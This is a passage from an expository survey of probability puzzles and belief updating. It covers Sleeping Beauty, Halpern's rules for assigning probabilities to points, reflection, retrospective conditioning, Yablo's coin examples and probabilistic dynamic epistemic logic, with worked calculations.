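| Double halfer | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The double halfer in the last row is certain on waking that it is Monday, which is a serious drawback of giving that pair of answers.

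Milano concludes that the two sides disagree about priors rather than about conditioning. Setting α to 1 assigns zero probability to the Tuesday after heads, and a halfer might justify this by saying that Beauty can never find herself in that situation. Milano replies that people who buy travel insurance assign some probability to dying in a crash, although they could never learn that they had died. This is a good reason to set α below 1, but setting it to 1/2 requires a further judgement about the days.

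### Two ways from runs to points

In *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered*, Halpern starts with probabilities for runs and compares two rules for extending them to points. An agent's local state at a given moment contains all the information she has access to. The points where she is in the same local state form an information set. When Beauty wakes, her information set contains one point from the heads run and two from the tails run.

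The first rule comes from Halpern's 1993 paper with Mark Tuttle. The points of I that lie on a run r share the run's probability among them:

P(the points of I on r) = P(r) / (the sum of P(r′) over all runs r′ that pass through I).

This rule need not settle how the points on a single run divide their share. Halpern names the other rule after Elga. It gives every point the full probability of its run and then rescales. If n(r′) is the number of points of I on r′, each point on r gets

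P(r) / (the sum of P(r′) × n(r′) over all runs r′ that pass through I).

If the coin lands heads with probability h, the Halpern–Tuttle rule leaves the probability of heads at h when Beauty wakes, while Elga's rule gives h/(h + 2(1 − h)) = h/(2 − h). For a fair coin, these probabilities are 1/2 and 1/3.

The gap is much wider if heads has probability 0.99 and leads to one waking, while tails has probability 0.01 and leads to 9,900 wakings. Beauty goes to sleep 99% certain of heads. By Elga's rule she wakes up 99% certain of tails, though she always knew that she would wake.

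Halpern proves that the two rules agree exactly when every run through I, apart from runs with probability zero, has the same number of points in I. (This assumes that where the Halpern–Tuttle rule leaves a run's share undivided, the share is divided equally among the run's points in I.) A system is synchronous if the agent always knows what time it is. In such a system, all the points in I have the same time, so each run through I has only one point there, and both rules reduce to conditioning on the runs she has not ruled out. The prisoners puzzle did not need points because prisoner a knows that it is morning when the jailer speaks.

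Halpern also uses the model to question one of Elga's steps. The probability of heads could be 1/2 when Beauty learns that it is Monday, yet differ from 1/2 conditional on its being Monday. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance, independent of the coin, that the researchers will tell her the day on Monday. If they tell her, both rules give heads 1/2. If they don't, the Halpern–Tuttle rule gives heads 2/3 conditional on its being Monday, provided she divides the probability of a tails run with no report equally between its two days. Her unconditional probability of heads in this case is 9/19, or about 0.47, rather than the 1/2 Halpern states, because she might have heard the day on Monday, forgotten it, and woken on Tuesday. This correction doesn't affect the objection that Elga treats the fact that it is Monday as interchangeable with a report of it, which a halfer can refuse to do.

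Frequencies and bets do not settle which rule is better. In 1,000 repetitions of the experiment, the coin lands heads about 500 times, and about 500 of the 1,500 wakings follow heads. Halfers count experiments and thirders count wakings. If Beauty guesses the coin's side at each waking and wins $1 when she is right, always guessing tails earns her an average of $1 per experiment and always guessing heads earns 50 cents. If the researchers pay only once per experiment, the two policies earn the same.

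Christopher Hitchcock devised a set of bets against halfers. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 if the coin lands tails. At each waking, she pays $10 for a ticket worth $20 if it landed heads. A halfer should find all these prices fair, but Beauty loses $5 either way. After heads she loses $15 and gains $10, and after tails she gains $15 and loses $10 twice. Halpern answered with a set of bets against thirders. On Sunday, Beauty pays $15 for a ticket worth $30 on heads, and on waking she pays $20 for a ticket worth $30 on tails. The second bet counts only once, however often she accepts it, and she again loses $5 either way. Each bookmaker wins by choosing how often the waking bet counts, so a careful halfer or thirder would take that into account before calling the price fair.

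### Forgetting and not knowing the time

Halpern argues that the puzzle arises from asynchrony, the agent's not knowing what time it is, rather than from forgetting. To show this, he removes the drug from the story. A woman knows that somebody has tossed a coin, and that she will hear the experiment is over after one round if it landed heads and after two if it landed tails. She forgets nothing, but she doesn't notice time passing. While she waits, she could be at the single point of the heads run or at either point of the tails run, and the two rules disagree just as they do for Beauty.

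Forgetting causes a different problem when the agent does know the time. A woman sees a coin land heads and knows that she will forget the result within a year. Her probability of heads will go from 1 back to 1/2, and conditioning cannot produce that change. But the two rules agree on what she should think at each date.

Asynchrony also affects van Fraassen's reflection principle. In the version Halpern discusses, an agent's present probability for an event should lie between the lowest and highest probabilities she might give it at some later time. A thirder breaks this rule because on Sunday she gives heads a probability of 1/2, although she is certain that on Monday she will give it 1/3.

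Elga accepts this and takes the case to count against the principle. By Monday morning Beauty has not ruled out any possible world, and the researchers have not yet given her the drug. But she now considers her place in time relevant to how the coin landed. Her probability for heads is 1/2 given that it is Monday and 0 given that it is Tuesday, so her overall probability must be lower than 1/2.

Halpern draws a different lesson from agents with perfect recall, whose local state always reveals which local states they have been through, ignoring immediate repetitions. He proves that for such agents the Halpern–Tuttle rule satisfies reflection and amounts to conditioning on the runs that are still possible, even if they don't know the time. Elga's rule can fail to do either. This favors the answer 1/2 if reflection is a fair requirement when Beauty cannot tell Monday from Tuesday. Conitzer (2015),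 in *A Devastating Example for the Halfer Rule*, doubts that it is. The reflection argument against thirders covers only Monday, and Beauty doesn't wake on Tuesday after heads.

An example that Frank Arntzenius credits to John Collins shows how odd reflection becomes when someone doesn't know the time. A prisoner has two clocks that both run at the right speed. Clock A initially reads 6 p.m. and clock B reads 7 p.m., and he thinks each is equally likely to be right. The lights will go out at midnight if a fair coin landed heads. When the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30 and the light is still on, he can rule out only the run in which B is right and the coin landed heads. Three equally likely runs remain, so heads has probability 1/3. Each remaining run has one point in this information set, so Halpern's two rules agree.

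Suppose it is really 11:30. If A is right, the clocks read 11:30 and 12:30, and he gives heads 1/3. If B is right, they read 10:30 and 11:30, and he still gives heads 1/2. The two cases are equally likely, so his average probability of heads at 11:30 is 5/12, although he started at 1/2. He passes Halpern's version of reflection only because that version allows all the weight to go on one of the two values.

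The averaging test fails here because the prisoner can't tell when it is 11:30. Halpern repairs the example by making A the correct clock, so the prisoner can tell, and having the lights depend on the jailer's clock, which matches either A or B. With probability 3/4 the light is on and the prisoner assigns heads probability 1/3, and with probability 1/4 it is off and he is certain of heads. The average is 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/2. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane had made essentially the same diagnosis in "Stopping to Reflect". They use the standard single probability space, in which the agent's information divides the runs into finer and finer partitions, and they stress how much the Sleeping Beauty arguments depend on having such a sequence of partitions.

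### What kind of report is a waking?

Someone outside the laboratory can learn about Beauty's wakings in different ways. Suppose that a friend with access to the records tosses a coin to choose Monday or Tuesday, looks up that day, and says that it was a waking day. The friend would say this with probability 1/2 after heads and 1 after tails, so

P(heads given the report) = (1/2 × 1/2) / (1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1) = 1/3.

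If the friend instead looks through the records and says that there was at least one waking, the report has probability 1 whichever way the coin landed, so the probability of heads stays at 1/2. It also stays at 1/2 if the friend picks one of the wakings at random and describes it. The used-car dealer's report had the same ambiguity.

Thirders think that Beauty's own waking is like the report about a random day. She doesn't know which day it is, but she finds that the researchers have woken her on it. Karlander and Spectre (2010), in *Sleeping beauty meets monday*, argue that she should condition on "this day is an experiment waking day". Others use analogous experiments. Rosenthal (2008), in *A mathematical analysis of the Sleeping Beauty problem*, uses a second coin to determine a single interview. Janssen and Pernice (2016), in *Sleeping Beauty on Monty Hall*, replace the possible wakings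 with possible contestants on a game show. If one of two candidates is picked at random on heads and both are picked on tails, a candidate who gets picked should assign heads a probability of 1/3.

Halfers can point out that the friend might have said the chosen day was not a waking day, and that the candidate might have stayed in the audience. Either outcome would have made heads certain, and the friend's listener passes the averaging test because such news was possible. Beauty cannot get such news, because she is asleep on the Tuesday after heads. The only report she can receive is that she is awake, and in this respect her waking is like the report of at least one waking.

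In 2002 Cian Dorr proposed a version of the Sleeping Beauty problem that removes the difference. The researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but after heads they use a weaker drug, so that on Tuesday her memory of Monday comes back after a minute. During the first minute after waking, she should give each combination of coin and day a probability of 1/4. If no memory comes back, she rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and the probability of heads falls to 1/3. Bradley objected that this Beauty can learn that it is the Tuesday after heads, whereas the original Beauty cannot.

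Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, tries to meet that objection by giving Beauty a lucid dream every night, in which she can reason but doesn't know whether it is Monday or Tuesday. By Lewis's reasoning, she has learned nothing relevant to the coin since Sunday, so heads still has probability 1/2. Some of that probability belongs to the Tuesday after heads, so the probability x that the coin landed heads and it is Monday must be less than 1/2. When the researchers wake her, she rules out the Tuesday after heads, and the probability of heads drops to x/(x + 1/2), which is less than 1/2 for every such x. If the days are equally probable in the dream and independent of the coin, x is 1/4 and heads has probability 1/3 when she wakes.

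Beauty still never learns that it is the Tuesday after heads, because she sleeps through that day. Ackermans argues that this is no reason to ignore the fact that she is awake, and gives another example. You don't know which day of June it is, and somebody tosses a coin out of your sight. If it lands heads, you will die in five seconds unless it is June 1. You are still alive after five seconds. Before the wait, "heads and June 1" had probability 1/60 and tails had 1/2, so heads now has probability 1/31. You should be nearly sure of tails, even though you could never have learned that you had died.

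This seems right, and it weakens the halfer's appeal to news that Beauty could not have received. But the person in June had an opinion about the date and the coin five seconds earlier, and so did the dreaming Beauty. If Beauty doesn't dream, she last had an opinion on these on Sunday, when she knew what day it was. A halfer can therefore reply that the dreams change the problem. Ackermans answers that a halfer who says this must give up the view that evidence alone limits what a person may rationally believe. By Ackermans's count, most published positions favour 1/3, though halfers still offer new defences.

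### Judy Benjamin and Beauty

Bovens (2010), in *Judy Benjamin is a Sleeping Beauty*, compares the puzzle with the lost soldier's radio message. He takes the limiting case in which headquarters tells Judy that if she is in Red territory, she is certainly in the headquarters area. Judy began with four equally probable quadrants, and the message rules out one of the two in Red. Beauty also has four combinations of coin and day, and waking rules out one of the two with heads. Bovens argues that the puzzles should have the same solution, with a probability of 1/3 for Red in one and for heads in the other.

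He took the argument back the same year in a paper written with José Luis Ferreira. *Monty Hall drives a wedge between Judy Benjamin and the Sleeping Beauty* (2010) traces the mistake to overlooking Shafer's point about protocols, which it illustrates with the Monty Hall problem.

Judy's probability of Red stays at 1/2 if headquarters always sends a message of this form about one of the two Red areas and tosses a coin to choose the area when she is in Blue. Beauty's researchers have no such choice. Her waking always corresponds to the message "if the coin landed heads, it is Monday", and never to "if the coin landed heads, it is Tuesday". If she starts with four equally probable combinations of coin result and day, being awake has probability 0 for heads and Tuesday and probability 1 for the other three, so her probability of heads falls to 1/3.

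The protocol thus blocks the step from one puzzle to the other, but it doesn't refute halfers, who deny that Beauty ever had four equally probable combinations. Woodcock (2025), in *Let's Make a Deal*, makes the bolder claim that Sleeping Beauty and Monty Hall are the same "paradox".

### Conditioning without "today"

Radford Neal's full non-indexical conditioning uses no self-locating propositions. Beauty conditions on everything she knows that doesn't depend on who or when she is, including every detail of her experience. If she notices a fly on the ceiling, she conditions on "Beauty has a waking with a fly on the ceiling", which is an ordinary event about the world.

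Dorr works out a case in *A challenge for halfers*. Suppose that wakings come in n equally probable kinds, and that the kinds on the two days are independent. Beauty finds herself in a waking of kind m. After heads, the probability that she has such a waking at some time is 1/n. After tails she has two chances, so it is 1 − ((n − 1)/n)², or 2/n − 1/n². Heads therefore has probability

(1/n) / (1/n + 2/n − 1/n²) = n/(3n − 1).

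Beauty's answer is 1/2 if all wakings are exactly alike, 2/5 if there are two kinds, about 0.34 if there are ten, and close to 1/3 if there are very many. Since real wakings differ in many small ways, Dorr concludes that her answer should be very near 1/3 in any realistic version of the problem.

The fly's effect is surprising because the fly has nothing to do with the coin, and any other detail would have had the same effect. Prisoner a reasoned similarly when he let either name raise his chances to 1/2. As in his case, the events overlap, because Beauty can have two different kinds of waking after tails. If one of her wakings were picked at random and its kind reported, each kind would have probability 1/n of being reported after either heads or tails, and the probability of heads would stay at 1/2.

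But a thirder can defend the calculation by pointing out that nobody picks out a waking, whereas the jailer gives only one of the two names that are true when a lives. After tails, Beauty observes both kinds of waking, one on each day, so she observes kind m at some time exactly when it occurs. The averaging test assumes that she receives exactly one of the possible reports, but after tails she may receive two.

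Conitzer uses a similar overlap to argue against the Halfer Rule, which rules out the worlds that Beauty's evidence excludes and keeps the relative probabilities of the rest. This rule gives worlds the same probabilities as the Halpern–Tuttle rule. In Conitzer's example, the researchers toss two fair coins on Sunday and wake Beauty on both days, showing her one coin on Monday and the other on Tuesday. She can't tell the coins apart, and the drug makes her forget Monday. Suppose she wakes and sees heads. What is the probability that the two coins landed the same way?

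On Sunday the probability that the two coins match was 1/2, and seeing one fair coin seems to give no information about whether the other matches it. But when Beauty sees heads, the Halfer Rule excludes only the world with two tails. The coins match in one of the three equally probable worlds that are left, so the probability falls to 1/3. It would do the same if she saw tails. This is Gardner's problem of the two children with coins in place of children, and the naive answer is wrong in the same way. Elga's rule gives the right answer, 2/4, because Beauty sees heads at four points and two of them are in the world where both coins landed heads.

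If the researchers then tell her what day it is, the Halfer Rule returns her probability to 1/2, whichever day they name. While she waits to hear, she knows that her probability is about to rise from 1/3 to 1/2, with no drug or sleep in between. Halpern's theorem about reflection doesn't apply to her, because on Tuesday she has forgotten which side she saw on Monday. So forgetting matters to the Halpern–Tuttle rule, even if the original puzzle can arise without it.

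Neal's method also gives 1/3 if Beauty notices only the coin. The error shrinks if she also notices irrelevant details. If these details distinguish n kinds of waking, the probability that the coins match is (2n − 1)/(4n − 1), which is about 0.49 for ten kinds and approaches 1/2 as n grows.

Conitzer also suggests a repair for halfers. Beauty could treat her present waking as chosen at random from all her wakings in the actual world. She would then see heads with probability 1 if both coins landed heads and 1/2 if only one did, so after seeing heads she would assign probability 1/2 to the coins matching. In the original problem, the repair leaves the probability of heads at 1/2.

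The repaired rule depends on what would have happened on other occasions. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty only on days when that day's coin landed heads. She then sees heads every time she wakes, so the repaired rule makes the three worlds in which she wakes equally probable and gives 1/3 for a match. A thirder says 1/2 in both versions. Conitzer thinks that halfers may find this dependence unappealing. They can reply that prisoner a's chances also depend on what the jailer would have said in other circumstances. A worse problem, which John Pittard showed with another example, is that this way of choosing can leave two people with the same information but different probabilities.

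### Bradley's dilemma

Schoenfield proposed handling self-locating information by conditioning on having learned E. Bradley asks whether the proposition "I learned E" is self-locating, and argues that the proposal fails either way.

Suppose a woman is certain on Sunday that today is Sunday. On Monday morning she conditions on "I learn today that today is Monday". She can infer that today is Monday, but conditioning does not remove her earlier certainty that today is Sunday, so she has the same problem as if she had conditioned on "today is Monday".

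Suppose instead that "she learns E" means only that she learns E at some time. Bradley tests this reading with an example of Schoenfield's. Beauty wakes ten times and forgets each waking. If she was blessed at birth, she meets a fairy on nine days and a demon on one. If she was cursed, the numbers are reversed. She thinks the blessing and the curse are equally likely. When she wakes and meets a fairy, she should become 90% confident that she is blessed. But she knew all along that she would learn at some time that she was meeting a fairy, so conditioning on that leaves her confidence at 50%.

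A referee suggested that when Beauty wakes, before she sees who is there, she could name the present moment t and then condition on "I see a fairy at t". Bradley agrees that this works within a single day. But it doesn't explain how she gets from Sunday's opinions to Monday's, since on Sunday she couldn't single out that moment. If "this day" meant Sunday when she formed her prior, seeing a fairy that day was irrelevant to her blessing.

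Neal's method gives a better reply to this half of the dilemma. Suppose each waking has one of 100 equally probable details, such as a particular fly on the ceiling. Beauty can then condition on having learned at some time that she was meeting a fairy while that fly was on the ceiling. This has probability 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 0.086, if she is blessed, and 0.01 if she is cursed. She becomes about 90% confident that she is blessed without using the word "today". The reply works only if her wakings differ in enough ways, and a halfer will object as before.

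Halpern's model avoids the other half of the problem. Beauty's points on Sunday and her points on waking do not overlap, so she can't get from one set to the other by conditioning. Instead, she keeps her probabilities for runs, whose truth does not change over time, and uses them to work out new probabilities for points whenever her information changes. "Today is Sunday" then has probability 0 once she no longer considers any Sunday point possible. But she needs a rule for working out the new probabilities, and the Halpern–Tuttle rule still gives her 1/2 while Elga's rule gives her 1/3.

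## What a probability space fixed in advance leaves out

When Beauty wakes, Halpern's model gives her new probabilities for points, but she still relies on the probabilities for runs that she had on Sunday. Nearly all the methods so far rely on probabilities fixed in advance in a similar way. Standard Bayesian models are static in the sense that, before any report arrives, the agent's prior already contains every opinion she could come to hold, as a conditional probability, and learning only selects one of them.

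Conditioning in a small space can produce only a few posteriors. Voorbraak (2013), in *Probabilistic Belief Change*, gives the simplest case, an agent who considers only whether p is true and starts with a probability of 1/2. Conditioning can change that probability to 1 or 0 or leave it at 1/2, but it cannot change it to 0.1. The woman who lost her keys has a space of four worlds, so she can reach only the posteriors that come from conditioning on one of its fifteen non-empty sets of worlds. As long as the kitchen and the study are both possible, the kitchen stays twice as probable as the study.

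Someone who fixes a probability space in advance assumes that the facts will not change while she learns about them, that she can list the possible reports, and that her old probabilities conditional on the evidence will still be right once she has it. Using a larger space works well for changing facts but much less well for surprises.

### Facts that change

Researchers who study belief change distinguish revision, which corrects beliefs about a world that has stayed the same, from update, which adjusts beliefs to a world that has changed. In *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, Friedman and Halpern give the example of a database that lists Table 7 in Office 1 and then receives the entry "Table 7 is in Office 2". Someone revising their beliefs would treat the old entry as a mistake, while someone updating them would conclude that somebody had moved the table.

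The choice affects other beliefs too. Suppose a clerk knows that exactly one of Tables 7 and 8 was in Office 2 at nine o'clock, and thinks each equally likely. She then hears that Table 7 is there. If the speaker is describing the arrangement at nine, Table 8 must be somewhere else. But if movers have since put Table 7 in Office 2, and would have done so wherever it was before, the probability that Table 8 is there remains 1/2.

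Friedman and Halpern reply that the world doesn't have to stand still for revision to work. Only the truth of the propositions does, and they point out that Bayesian updating makes a similar assumption. "Table 7 is in Office 2" can stop being true, but "Table 7 is in Office 2 at noon" cannot. If every proposition carries a time, a world becomes a whole history, and the clerk can condition as usual. Let m be her probability that the movers came between nine and noon, whatever the arrangement was at nine, and suppose that nobody moves Table 8. Table 7 is in Office 2 at noon with probability 1/2 + m/2, and both tables are there with probability m/2. So

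P(Table 8 is there at noon given that Table 7 is) = m/(1 + m).

If she is sure that nobody came, this is 0, the answer from revision. If she is sure that the movers came, it is 1/2, the answer from update. If m is 1/10, it is 1/11. The same rule gives all three answers, which differ only because of her prior opinion about the movers.

Friedman and Halpern study theories that rank possibilities by plausibility instead of giving them numbers. They show that revision and update both amount to conditioning a prior ranking of histories. Once they add times to the propositions, a system built for update meets nearly all the requirements for revision. The main exception is that its ranking may not compare every pair of histories.

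Histories also let people change their minds about the past, which the usual rules for update handle badly. A woman parks her car with a full tank, goes indoors, and later finds the car where she left it. Then she notices that the tank is no longer full. Her husband has a key and may have taken the car out. But under update, as Friedman and Halpern model it, the preferred explanations are those in which odd events happen as late as possible, so she would conclude that the fuel vanished after she came back outside. A prior over histories lets her compare the explanations by their probabilities instead. If she gave a trip by her husband a probability of 0.05 and a sudden leak 0.001, and nothing else could explain the missing fuel, the probability of a trip is now about 0.98.

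This solves most of the problem of changing facts, provided that the agent knows what time it is, which Sleeping Beauty does not. But it also requires the clerk to have thought of the movers beforehand. Friedman and Halpern mention a similar gap in the theories they study, which assume that an observation gives no information beyond the fact observed. A trekker in Nepal who finds out that it is raining in Boston also learns something about Nepal, perhaps that it has cable television. She is unlikely to have set out with a probability for hearing about Boston's weather there.

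### A message nobody foresaw

Prisoner a expects the jailer to name b or c. Suppose that in the morning the jailer names nobody and instead brings him a second blanket, a possibility a had never considered. He takes the blanket as a mildly good sign and changes his probabilities for w_a, w_b and w_c from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

That seems a sensible reaction, but he can't reach it by conditioning in either of his spaces. In the space of three worlds, conditioning can rule out w_b but can't make it half as probable as w_a. The space of four runs has no run with a blanket in it. He could have added "some other message" to his list of reports, but with a single probability for everything he had failed to imagine, he still wouldn't have known how to interpret a blanket.

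*Updating Subjective Probability* (Diaconis and Zabell, 1982) describes a more serious case. Doctors are planning three operations with a new procedure and have assigned probabilities to the eight possible sequences of success and failure. A colleague then tells them that another hospital has performed the operation 100 times, with 80 successes. This news doesn't correspond to any set of the eight sequences.

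In one of the four responses Diaconis and Zabell consider, the doctors simply reassess everything. In another, they treat their own operations and the other hospital's as alike, apart from their results. If they initially thought every success rate equally likely, the news would raise the probability that all three of their operations succeed from 1/4 to about 1/2. However, the other hospital may have very different patients. In a third response, the doctors use Jeffrey's rule. Because the news doesn't concern the order of successes and failures, they choose new probabilities for the number of successes and keep sequences with the same number equally probable.

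The remaining option is retrospective conditioning, in which the doctors pretend they haven't heard the news, construct a prior on a space large enough to include it, and then condition on it. Diaconis and Zabell point to psychological research on how hard it is to set aside what one knows. They add that the method is no simpler in principle than starting again, because once E has happened, judging P(A and E) for each A takes the same work as judging the new probability of A directly. In *Some Alternatives to Bayes' Rule* (1983), they call the general difficulty "the problem of unanticipated knowledge".

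### Building the space afterwards

Another defect of retrospective conditioning is that it almost always succeeds. Diaconis and Zabell prove that, with finitely many worlds, a move from P to Q can be represented as conditioning in some larger space if and only if Q assigns probability zero to every world that has probability zero under P.

The construction is short. Let E be the new event, and choose a number B at least as large as every ratio Q(w)/P(w), leaving aside worlds where P(w) is zero. Then set

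P(E given w) = Q(w) / (B × P(w)).

None of these values exceeds 1, so they are valid probabilities. Multiplying by P(w) gives P(w and E) = Q(w)/B. The Q(w)'s sum to 1, so P(E) = 1/B, and dividing P(w and E) by P(E) gives P(w given E) = Q(w), as required. The condition on Q is also necessary, since a world with probability zero still has probability zero after conditioning.

For prisoner a, the ratios are 3/2, 3/4 and 3/4, so B can be 3/2.

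| World | Before | After | Probability of a blanket in this world | Probability of this world with a blanket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w_a (a lives) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| w_b (b lives) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |
| w_c (c lives) | 1/3 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/6 |

The last column sums to 2/3, and dividing its entries by 2/3 gives 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4. Prisoner a can therefore claim to have conditioned all along, in a space where the jailer always brings him a blanket if he is to live and does so half the time if he isn't.

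This space has an awkward consequence, because a could have inferred from a morning without a blanket that he was certain to die. But B can be larger. If it is 300, the jailer brings a blanket with probability 1/200 if a is to live and 1/400 otherwise, and a morning without one barely changes a's chances. The two spaces need to share only the ratio of two to one, which a can find from the posterior he has already adopted.

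With infinitely many worlds, the theorem is more restrictive, because a single B has to work for all of them. Diaconis and Zabell give the example of the Poisson and geometric distributions over the whole numbers. Large numbers are so much less probable under the Poisson that the ratio of geometric to Poisson probability grows without limit as the numbers increase. Conditioning therefore can't turn a Poisson distribution into a geometric one, though it can turn any geometric distribution into any Poisson.

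For finite problems like the prisoner's, a probability space built afterwards can justify almost any change of mind. The same method would have produced a suitable E if the blanket had convinced a that he was doomed, or if he had changed his opinion because he slept badly. It even justifies his original move to 1/2 on hearing "b will die", which is correct if the jailer names b whenever he truthfully can. The mistake shows up only when we ask what a would have thought on hearing c's name.

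Huttegger extends the theorem to ask that question. The extended condition is the averaging test with the weights left open, and it does catch prisoner a. But it needs the other posteriors, and someone surprised by a message has usually given no thought to what she would have believed without it. (Shafer's demand for a protocol announced in advance looks much less fussy from here.)

Passing the extended test is not enough for rational learning either. Huttegger describes an agent with two possible posteriors, each of which gives 90% probability to her having the other one. A prior of 1/2 for each is their average, so a larger space exists, but she will end up giving only 10% probability to the posterior she actually has. Huttegger also shows that someone can be certain of a proposition on Monday and of its negation on Tuesday, even though both opinions come from conditioning the same prior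 on different evidence. Huttegger treats the existence of a larger space as at best a necessary condition for rational learning. That seems right, and for a single unforeseen message the condition is very weak.

### Probabilities that shift inside the evidence

Even if the agent foresaw E, she may want to revise her probabilities conditional on E when she learns it. Conditioning on E doesn't allow this because it is rigid, meaning that it leaves those conditional probabilities unchanged.

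Diaconis and Zabell quote Frank Ramsey's early concern that coming to know something might "for psychological reasons profoundly alter" a person's whole system of beliefs. They also cite the statistician I. J. Good's observation that probabilities can change through calculation alone. Prisoner a might change his probability from 1/2 to 1/3 by working through the jailer's four runs, without any new evidence about the pardon.

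Yablo objects to rigidity because people who learn E also pick up hints about how it is true. In his example, Al, Betty and Cleo each toss a fair coin, and a woman has bet that all three will land heads. She learns that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads. Conditioning on this gives a probability of 1/3 that both did and 1/6 that all three did. Yablo describes several ways she might have learned this fact.

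| How she learns that Al's coin or Betty's landed heads | Both landed heads | All three landed heads |
|---|---|---|
| A sign tells her that it isn't true that neither did | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| She sees one of the two land heads but can't tell whose it is | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| She twice glimpses a coin showing heads, and judges it an even chance that she saw both coins | 3/4 | 3/8 |

Conditioning on the bare disjunction is right only in the first row.

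The obvious Bayesian reply is the familiar advice to condition on the whole report, because in the other rows she learned more than the disjunction. In the second row, she learned that the coin on the left landed heads. If she conditions on that, the other coin still has a 1/2 probability of heads, and the table's figures follow without violating rigidity.

Yablo sees nothing definitely wrong with this reply but doubts that it gives people a usable rule. The full description of what the woman saw might be bafflingly complicated, and she would need to know beforehand how probable each result was given that description. Yablo says that "a just-so story can almost always be concocted" by putting the right clues into E, and Diaconis and Zabell's theorem confirms this.

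Still, some of these stories are good. The woman who sees one coin could have written down her space before the toss, with two coins and two positions. In the third row, using such a space keeps her from making a mistake. Suppose that before looking, she thought the second glimpse equally likely to show the same coin or the other one. She would see heads twice with probability 1/2 if it was the same coin and 1/4 if it wasn't. Seeing heads twice is therefore evidence that she saw the same coin twice, and the chance that she saw both coins drops to 1/3. The probability that both coins landed heads is then 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1/2 = 2/3. Yablo's 3/4 is correct if the even chance is her opinion after both glimpses, but wrong if she carried it over from before she looked.

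Yablo's own rule, active conditioning, assigns new probabilities to what the experience might have shown her, then uses them as weights to average her old probabilities conditional on each possibility, as Jeffrey's rule would. In the second row, she gives probability 1/2 to having seen Al's coin and 1/2 to having seen Betty's, and in either case the unseen coin has a 1/2 chance of heads. This works, but the old conditional probabilities concern the experience as well as the coins, so she needs a prior that covers ways of learning, which is much of what the sophisticated space was meant to provide. The rule differs from that space mainly in taking the new weights from her judgement at the time.

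An example that Yablo takes from Stephan Krämer is harder for anyone who represents reports as sets of worlds. A doctor tells a patient that his ankle is "sprained, or sprained and broken". This is true in exactly the same worlds as "sprained". If a break had probability 1/2 and was independent of a sprain, conditioning on that set leaves it at 1/2, yet the patient should surely worry more. Grünwald and Halpern's notation would count the two diagnoses as one report. A Bayesian can fix this by distinguishing reports by their wording. If the doctor is three times as likely to use the longer form when a sprained ankle is also broken, the probability of a break rises to 3/4. Yablo gets the same figure by supposing that the doctor's remark is equally likely to convey only that the ankle is sprained or that it is both sprained and broken. The ratio in the first calculation and the equal likelihood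 in the second are both assumed without explanation.

Jeffrey's rule is rigid too, since it keeps the old proportions within each cell of its partition. Leitgeb and Pettigrew start from the norm that people should minimize the inaccuracy of their opinions, and show that it leads to a rule other than Jeffrey's unless they also assume rigidity. So anyone who justifies Jeffrey's rule by accuracy needs a further reason to keep those proportions.

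### Adding events as they happen

Another approach, used in dynamic epistemic logic, is to enlarge the space each time something happens instead of looking for one space that covers everything. This logic studies how announcements and other events change what people know, and it also accounts for statements that become false when somebody makes them. If a villager tells the hiker "the bridge is closed and you don't know it", he may be right, but once she believes him she does know it. The probability of a statement given itself is 1, so someone who reads conditional probability carelessly would conclude that she should now be certain of a statement that has just become false.

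van Benthem, Gerbrandy and Kooi (2006), in *Dynamic Update with Probabilities*, add numbers to this logic and separate three kinds of probability. Prior probabilities concern the worlds. Occurrence probabilities concern which event happens in each world, and so play the part of the protocol. Observation probabilities concern which event the agent thinks she has just witnessed. After an event, the new possibilities are pairs of a world and an event, and the probability of each pair is proportional to the product

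P(world) × P(event given world) × P(observing that event).

In their example, a three-year-old called Mary may have taken a cookie. Her mother thinks the chance that she did is 1/2. If Mary took it, she admits this with probability 0.3 and denies it with probability 0.7. If she didn't, she says so. When her mother asks, Mary mumbles her answer. Her mother assigns probability 0.8 to having heard a yes and 0.2 to having heard a no.

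| What happened | Prior | Occurrence | Observation | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| took it, said yes | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.12 | 12/29 |
| took it, said no | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.07 | 7/29 |
| didn't take it, said no | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 10/29 |

The probability that Mary took the cookie has gone up to 19/29, or about 0.66. The mother began with two possibilities and now has three, although she has gained information. Van Benthem and colleagues contrast this with the usual picture of conditioning, in which the space only shrinks.

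The mother's observation probability of 0.8 has to describe the sound alone, before she allows for how seldom Mary confesses, because after the calculation her probability that Mary said yes is 12/29, about 0.41. If the 0.8 were her considered opinion about what Mary said, Jeffrey's rule would be the right one, and the probability that Mary took the cookie would be about 0.88. Van Benthem and colleagues discuss this clash with Jeffrey's rule and let agents weight the factors differently. For plain facts, one choice of weights gives Jeffrey's answer.

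This method may not be a real alternative to conditioning. The mother would also reach 19/29 in an ordinary sophisticated space whose runs include the mumble, provided that the mumble was four times as likely to come from a yes as from a no. Van Benthem and colleagues prove that the observation probabilities can be folded into the occurrence probabilities. Their method is more convenient, since the modeller can describe each event when it comes up instead of planning for all of them at the start. But an event described afterwards is open to the same abuse as the prisoner's blanket. They also treat successive events as independent, so the system as it stands doesn't let the mother use one answer to judge how far to trust the next, which the hiker could do with her villager.

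### Possibilities that come to mind late

Sometimes the space leaves out a world. The woman looking for her keys realizes that she might have left them in her gym bag, which was not among her four places. She can't condition on this, because conditioning only removes possibilities. In 1983 Diaconis and Zabell ended their review with the problem of extending a probability to a larger space while changing it as little as possible, and wrote that "any semblance of a general theory is presently lacking".

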